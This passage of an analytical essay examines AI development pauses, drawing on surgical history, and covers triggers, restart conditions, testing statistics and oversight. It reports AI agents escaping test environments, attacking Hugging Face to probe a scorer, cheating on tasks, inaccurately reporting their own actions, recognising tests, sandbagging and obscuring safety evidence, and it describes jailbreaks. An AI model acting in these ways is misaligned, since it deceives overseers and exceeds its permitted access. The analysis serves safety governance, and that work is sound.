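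Hunt's better argument is that governments have a selfish reason to be careful, because a country that builds AI into its armed forces could lose control of its own weapons. But a government will act on that reason only if it believes the danger is real.

Competition can also give companies a selfish reason to support a slowdown. EconoTimes suggests that a pause might postpone stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards could shut out smaller competitors, and a pause would give the leading companies time to recover what they spent on existing models. These motives make a joint pause more likely, but they also give outsiders a reason to check what the pause restricts.

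### Progress stored up for later

During a pause in training, chips would keep improving and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, companies could use all of these advances at once. Alexander calls the hardware part of this problem "compute overhang". The sudden jump could make AI more dangerous, because gradual progress lets developers find faults in each model before building a slightly stronger one.

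The number of American heart transplant centres jumped in the mid-1980s, after the earlier pause in transplants. The increase was mostly welcome because doctors had by then learned more about keeping patients alive and had a better drug, cyclosporine. During an AI pause, developers would also gain the means to build more capable models, whether or not anyone had learned to control them.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow by 7% during a 90-day pause and by a factor of 2.6 during a pause as long as the liver surgeons'. The total computing power available would grow more if companies kept building data centres. The jump is a serious objection to pausing for years while letting everything except training continue, but a minor one to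 pausing for a few weeks.

It also assumes that progress would otherwise be gradual, which was easier to believe in 2023. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast was plausible. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If this continues, developers could face a sudden jump in capabilities even if they never pause.

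### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another of the 2023 debaters, feared that governments would lose control of how long a pause lasted. He cited the temporary halt to nuclear tests above ground, which became permanent, and regulation so strict that construction of nuclear power plants almost ceased. A pause on AI might be especially hard to end, because nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions, and a law that required proof would never allow work to resume. Officials would also have a reason to keep the ban, since they would be blamed for a disaster that followed lifting it but rarely for the benefits lost by keeping it.

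The mitral valve case shows that even an unofficial pause can last far too long when nobody is responsible for reviewing it. The liver case is more encouraging, because Starzl's team resumed the operation within four years even though, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Transplanted Organs*, people had come to see it as too difficult ever to try again.

Alexander doubted that governments could stop AI permanently. He expected public support to collapse once a ban affected people's own computers, and thought treaties were more likely to fail than to lead to a world dictatorship. But he admitted that Californians a century ago would not have believed how effectively their state would prevent house building.

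The greater danger with a company's self-imposed pause is that it will end too soon, as OpenAI's first halt did. Nobody lost a fortune while mitral surgery was suspended, but AI companies have to satisfy investors and worry about rivals. Barnett's worry applies mainly to a legal ban, especially one that requires proof of safety.

### People who would lose by waiting

Every surgical pause harmed patients who went untreated and were not included in the death counts, and a pause in AI could also harm patients by delaying treatments. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

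Whether a pause would save lives overall depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, as a rough calculation shows. About 15 million people die worldwide in 90 days. Suppose that a 90-day pause delayed all of AI's medical benefits by 90 days, and that those benefits would have prevented a tenth of the deaths. The pause would then lead to 1.5 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives on average than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will find this condition easy to meet, as long as the pause does reduce the risk, but people who think extinction is practically impossible, or who expect a pause to hand the lead to a reckless developer, will not.

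The calculation probably overstates the harm of a short pause in training. A hospital that suspended heart transplants withdrew the only treatment its patients had. An AI company can stop training and leave its existing models in use, so medical researchers would lose only improvements to those models. A very long pause is harder to justify. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of catastrophe or severe social decline within a century. He gave these as personal guesses, and they led him to favour short, carefully chosen pauses.

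### Weeks compared with years

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over *m* months. The table shows how far competitors would advance during one company's pause if the trend held.

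| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 0.13 | 9% |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 6 weeks | 0.38 | 30% |
| Upper end of Amodei's proposed wait | 90 days | 0.82 | 77% |
| Time needed to measure one-year survival | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Pause in liver replacement | 42 months | 11.7 | About 3,250 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last another year, so the last figure is not a forecast, but it shows why a company could not copy the liver surgeons on its own. Even waiting a year for follow-up data, which any transplant team would consider normal, would leave the company more than three doublings behind. Medicare took over six years to study heart transplants and write its rule, long enough for about 20 doublings at this rate.

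The trend may exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Other forecasters expect progress to speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones in 2027. A 42-month pause that began now would last until the middle of 2030.

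Some AI safety work is faster than medical research. Starzl's team did about 240 dog transplants in 14 months, while a company can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during its delay, though that number does not measure how serious they were. Six weeks may be enough to repair software and repeat tests, but it is not enough to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. AI that speeds up research will not necessarily make governments faster.

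### Operations that never came back

Not every experimental procedure succeeds, but valve surgery and liver and heart transplants all became routine, which makes it seem natural for a pause to end in success. The Minnesota surgeon Owen Wangensteen introduced gastric freezing in 1962 to treat duodenal ulcers. The patient swallowed a balloon, and a machine pumped very cold liquid through it to chill the stomach and reduce its acid. Many patients said they felt better, and doctors treated thousands of people. In 1969 Ruffin and colleagues published a trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that assigned 160 patients to real or sham freezing without telling them which they received. Freezing worked no better than the sham, and doctors abandoned it for good.

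Doctors needed a fair comparison to discover that this treatment was useless. Counting deaths would not have revealed this, because most patients survived and many seemed to improve. AI developers risk a similar mistake if they judge a new safeguard by how well the model behaves afterwards, without testing the same model with the safeguard switched off.

Surgeons returned to transplanting hearts from apes and monkeys more than once and failed each time. The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* recounts that criticism of James Hardy's 1964 operation put surgeons off until 1977, when Christiaan Barnard tried a baboon heart and a chimpanzee heart. In 1984 Leonard Bailey gave a baboon heart to an infant known as Baby Fae, who lived for 20 days before rejection destroyed the heart. Twenty years after Hardy's attempt, surgeons had still not solved rejection between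 species.

Nobody has a complete list of the operations that surgeons suspended, so the share that should have been resumed is unknown. Some AI systems, like some operations, may not be worth bringing back. OpenAI resumed training in October, but it did not plan to resume work on the model that had escaped in September.

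## What a pause with restart conditions would have to specify

Surgeons who stopped performing an experimental operation rarely wrote down what would let them start again, and the rules for AI have the same gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

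Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early remedy in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the capability, add safeguards and resume once they met certain safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law could hold them to the scheme. Alaga and Schuett recognised that it might break competition law, three years before chatbot subscribers sued over the slowdown. They left most of the numbers for others to work out.

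### The trigger

Several later proposals use computing power as the trigger because it is easy to measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, a level some models had already passed by 2025. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also prefer a computing limit, because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

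But computing power is only loosely related to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a pause of three and a half years, as long as the liver surgeons', a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken about 47 times as much computing when the pause began. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts keep revising the limit, while Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

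Other proposals try to tie restrictions more directly to the danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research in advance and slow that research only if it crossed them. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the thresholds could accept this, because they would expect no slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options. The most ambitious would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

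Few proposals base a pause on harm that has already happened. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit for such an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

An outcome trigger also needs a numerical threshold, and a threshold based on few cases can mislead. The first seven liver transplants had no survivors, but that count alone could not show that the operation was hopeless. If each patient has a chance *p* of surviving, the chance that seven in a row die is (1 − p)^7. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 0.35, so the seven deaths were still compatible at 95% confidence with a true survival rate of up to about 35%. Of the first 93 liver patients in Denver, 29% lived for a year, and at that rate seven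 deaths in a row would happen about 9% of the time.

AI companies need to show that failures are rare, and a single failure can cast doubt on that. Suppose a company believes its agents escape from their test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If it is right, the chance of any escape in the first 500 runs is at most 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, so one escape that early is a good reason to stop and investigate.

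The company would still have to define a serious escape. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for a related problem, jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily people can find it. A similar scale for escapes could separate an agent that reads a public web page from one that breaks into another company.

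### What stops, and who can stop it

The essay *AI breakout time* lists several things a pause could forbid. Governments could freeze every company at its current level, or let the laggards catch up with the leader but let no one go further. They could also forbid development past a dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips anyone may hold.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 had a narrow scope. It covered "internal activities involving Astra" that did not meet the company's new security controls, but Perez notes that development of the model continued.

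In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of running an existing model from the danger of creating a stronger one. Pausing training removes only the second danger, so after an escape the company should stop using the model with tools before it stops training.

Stopping an agent can be difficult. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms may control them, and an agent cut off at one may carry on through another. None of these interventions can recall a message or payment the agent has already sent. Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80%. Where someone might have stopped an agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical means rather than the authority.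 A pause order should therefore list what has to stop and require somebody to check that it has.

Most existing rules let the company decide whether to pause. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that did not depend on the regulated company's judgement, one in Korea and one in Vietnam. Companies can also pause without telling anyone. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some training in February, after finding that a model was cheating on its tasks, and had frozen part of its training setup in April. Both steps may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company could learn from them for months.

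*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post, summarises a proposal that would let an international network of government AI safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working by default unless someone regularly renews their authorisation, so that a company would need permission to continue. Such a scheme would still have to specify who renews the authorisation and on what evidence.

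Because a delay of a few days does little harm, it makes sense to let the company, an embedded evaluator or a regulator start a short pause, and to require stronger evidence for prolonging it. Perez suggests that an emergency order should give reasons, set conditions for resuming, name who can certify that the company has met them, and expire quickly unless officials show that it is still necessary.

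Expiry also limits the harm from false alarms. In June 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the government issued an order against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both for all users. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same software flaws, but most users still lost access for nearly three weeks.

### Research during the pause

Starzl's team could restart liver transplants because it had spent the pause working on dogs and kidney patients. An AI company that did no safety research during a pause would have little new to show at the end.

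The simplest option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which is easy to check but leaves none for safety research. Another option would require them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

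Gan calculates what such research might achieve, using the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measured data. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario is 75%. In the alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. Because computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers receive 13% less value over five years. The result depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

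### What has to be true before work resumes

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how an international limit on AI might end. He assumed that China and the NATO countries had agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets criteria for ending it entirely. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

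Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in the following order. Accuracy means a condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are working hard to satisfy it on paper. Preservation of sovereignty means a country keeps a plausible way out. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition holds, and precedent means earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

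| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
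| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions decided later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions of this kind, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an expert consensus that the methods work. A public statement they quote, which tens of thousands of people signed in 2025, would also require "strong public buy-in". These are reasonable aims, but governments could easily disagree about whether the world had met them.

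An absence of incidents is easier to check, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. A quiet period under the limit is also weak evidence about what would happen without it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the member countries would have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

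The deadline would prevent an endless pause, but it weakens the safety test. A country that wants to resume has little reason to accept strict conditions in the fourth year, because the limit lapses unless members agree to extend it. Finke's plan would work better if the limit were automatically extended for a fixed period whenever members failed to agree.

### How much clean runs prove

A single company's pause can have more exact conditions than a treaty. Suppose the company must show, at 95% confidence, that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If it sees no failures, it needs about 30,000 runs, by the rule p = 3/n, where p is the upper bound on the failure rate and n is the number of runs. If it sees one failure, it needs about 47,000 runs in total.

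This test can reject good models, and companies can pass it with worse ones by retrying. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs on average, ten times better than the standard, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance of passing, but a company that tried ten times, with trivial changes between attempts, would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Companies should therefore register each attempt in advance and report them all.

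The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company runs each of 300 tasks 100 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the company learns little more than it would from 300 runs. Those 300 runs would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Clean runs prove even less if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in them. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and they support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times.

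METR's investigators concluded, in a passage that Perez quotes, that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that graded their work. This shows that models can act on their situation in a test, at considerable length, instead of simply doing the task, though it doesn't prove that the agents behaved better when they believed they were being tested. A model's account of a run may also be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports of its own actions show.

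People can also miss a weakness. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total, and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by hiding tests among real work, using tasks the company has never seen and comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere. The AI Futures Project also suggests giving a model extra training on the tested skill, since a sudden improvement could mean that it had been underperforming on purpose. Even with these measures, the tests would provide weaker evidence than 30,000 independent runs, so a company should also have to explain what caused the failure and show that its fix works.

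### The judge, the stages and a relapse

Proposals differ most over who should judge the evidence. The AI Futures Project wants several outside assessors with employee-level access. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Scher and colleagues would put an executive council led by the United States and China in charge of the agreement, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. A council of governments has more power to enforce a decision, but it would be too slow to assess an escape at one company.

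The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 shows that a staged restart under outside review can be quick. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

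This halt applied to use, and the fault behind it was narrow enough for a classifier to fix. Nobody outside the government knew beforehand what would satisfy it, and the public has had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of the tests. The same sequence would work better if the conditions for restarting were published in advance.

Training can also resume in stages. Finke expects governments to raise the limit on computing power in steps, which would reduce the sudden jump in capability that critics of pauses fear. A single company could start with offline use and end with a public release. Each stage limits the damage if the tests have missed something. The FDA tried to limit damage this way in 1985, when it decided to approve the remaining artificial hearts one at a time.

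Much less attention has gone to what should happen if a model fails again after a restart. Alaga and Schuett's scheme simply repeats the pause after each failure. The AI Futures Project adds that a company should withdraw a model it catches trying to pass its own goals to its successor, and wait for good safeguards. It would also help to distinguish new faults from returning ones. A new fault may call for another fix, but if the old one returns, the company probably misunderstood the first failure, and the judge was probably wrong to accept its explanation.

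### An invented example

The company, events and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield, an AI developer, has agreed on a rule with its regulator. If one of its agents enters an outside system without permission, Larkfield must stop training the model behind that agent and stop using it with tools. It may keep selling its older models.

During run 400 of a test, an agent finds a password and logs in to a university's server. Larkfield had claimed that this would happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If that were true, the chance of an escape within 400 runs would be at most 4%. That evening, an embedded evaluator declares a pause, which will end after 30 days unless the regulator renews it. Engineers shut down the agent's program, its tools and the model, and the evaluator confirms the shutdown. Larkfield warns the university.

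Larkfield's staff repeat the task 1,000 times in a sealed copy of the system, and the agent escapes 20 times. They find two causes: the task was impossible and gave the agent no acceptable way to stop trying, and a server for downloading software was open to the internet. They fix both and run the task another 1,000 times without an escape. If the escape rate were still 2%, only about two in a billion sets of 1,000 runs would have no escapes. The fix clearly works on this task, but the result is not evidence that it works on others.

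The regulator's assessor therefore sets two further tests. The model must complete 30,000 runs without an escape, on varied tasks that Larkfield has not seen. The automatic shutdown must work in 60 out of 60 surprise drills, which would show that it fails less than 5% of the time. Larkfield can do 3,000 runs a day, so the first test takes ten days. Larkfield passes both tests, and the assessor allows a staged return.

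| Stage | What Larkfield may do | What it must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the model internally, without internet access | 10,000 monitored runs of real work with no attempt to escape |
| 2 | Resume training | A new 30,000-run test of the updated model |
| 3 | Use the model with limited internet access | 30,000 monitored runs with no attempt to escape |
| 4 | Release it to selected customers | 30 days without a serious incident |

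Midway through stage 3, after 7,000 runs, the monitors block an attempt to escape by a new route. The chance of an attempt this early would be about 50% if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 runs, and about 7% if it were 1 in 100,000. The model is probably worse than Larkfield hoped, so the company returns to stage 1, fixes the new fault and repeats the tests. Under the rule, Larkfield would abandon the model if the original cause led to a second escape.

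Without the relapse, Larkfield would have finished in about three months, with training stopped for only the first five weeks or so. A company could probably do that without losing its place to a competitor.

### Three ways this could fail

Larkfield could look less hard for escapes, since each one it finds delays it by at least a month and those it misses have no immediate consequences for it. Transplant hospitals could protect their survival rates by turning away risky patients, and Larkfield could similarly protect its record by giving its agents easy tasks. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve companies made little or no commitment to test their models at regular intervals, and that nine made little commitment to monitor released models for new dangers.

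The regulator could fix the number and difficulty of the runs Larkfield must monitor. It could also plant fake escapes to measure how many the monitors catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, then 30,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of about 1 escape in 9,000 runs. If they catch only 25, the limit is 1 in 5,000. Hiding an escape should lead to a much longer pause than reporting one. Outsiders will sometimes find out about an escape anyway. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

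A judge who depends on Larkfield is a harder problem. The assessor in the example works for the regulator, but still uses Larkfield's computers, records and staff. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe. Embedded evaluators working under a contract have less protection than those with a legal right of access, because the company can decline to renew the contract. Few companies have strong internal checks either. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies zero on involving internal auditors.

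The regulator should choose the assessor, pay the fee from a levy on all developers, and let the assessor publish. The regulator should also keep its own copy of the records where neither Larkfield nor its agents can change them.

Even that may not be enough once AI does most of the analysis. Anthropic accepts in its own policy that such systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to obscure it. It therefore requires "very high evidentiary standards", which Perez calls a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. An assessor would then need tests that did not rely on the model or close copies of it, and nobody has shown that such tests would be good enough.

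A company might never be able to meet some restart conditions. Larkfield could meet a standard of 1 in 10,000 with ten days of testing, but a standard of 1 in a million would take 1,000 days. An expiry date prevents an endless pause but lets a company wait it out without fixing anything. A better rule would require the assessor to state at each renewal what evidence was missing and how Larkfield could produce it. If Larkfield could not produce it, the company should have to abandon the model but be free to start another.

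Gan shows that a whole policy can be impossible in the same way. In his scenario, a company must keep danger below a ceiling without falling more than 12 months behind its original schedule, which gives it 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. This takes a little over 17 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it takes more than 30 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Whoever writes such a rule should decide beforehand which of the two to relax, because a company with a competitor close behind will want to give up the ceiling.
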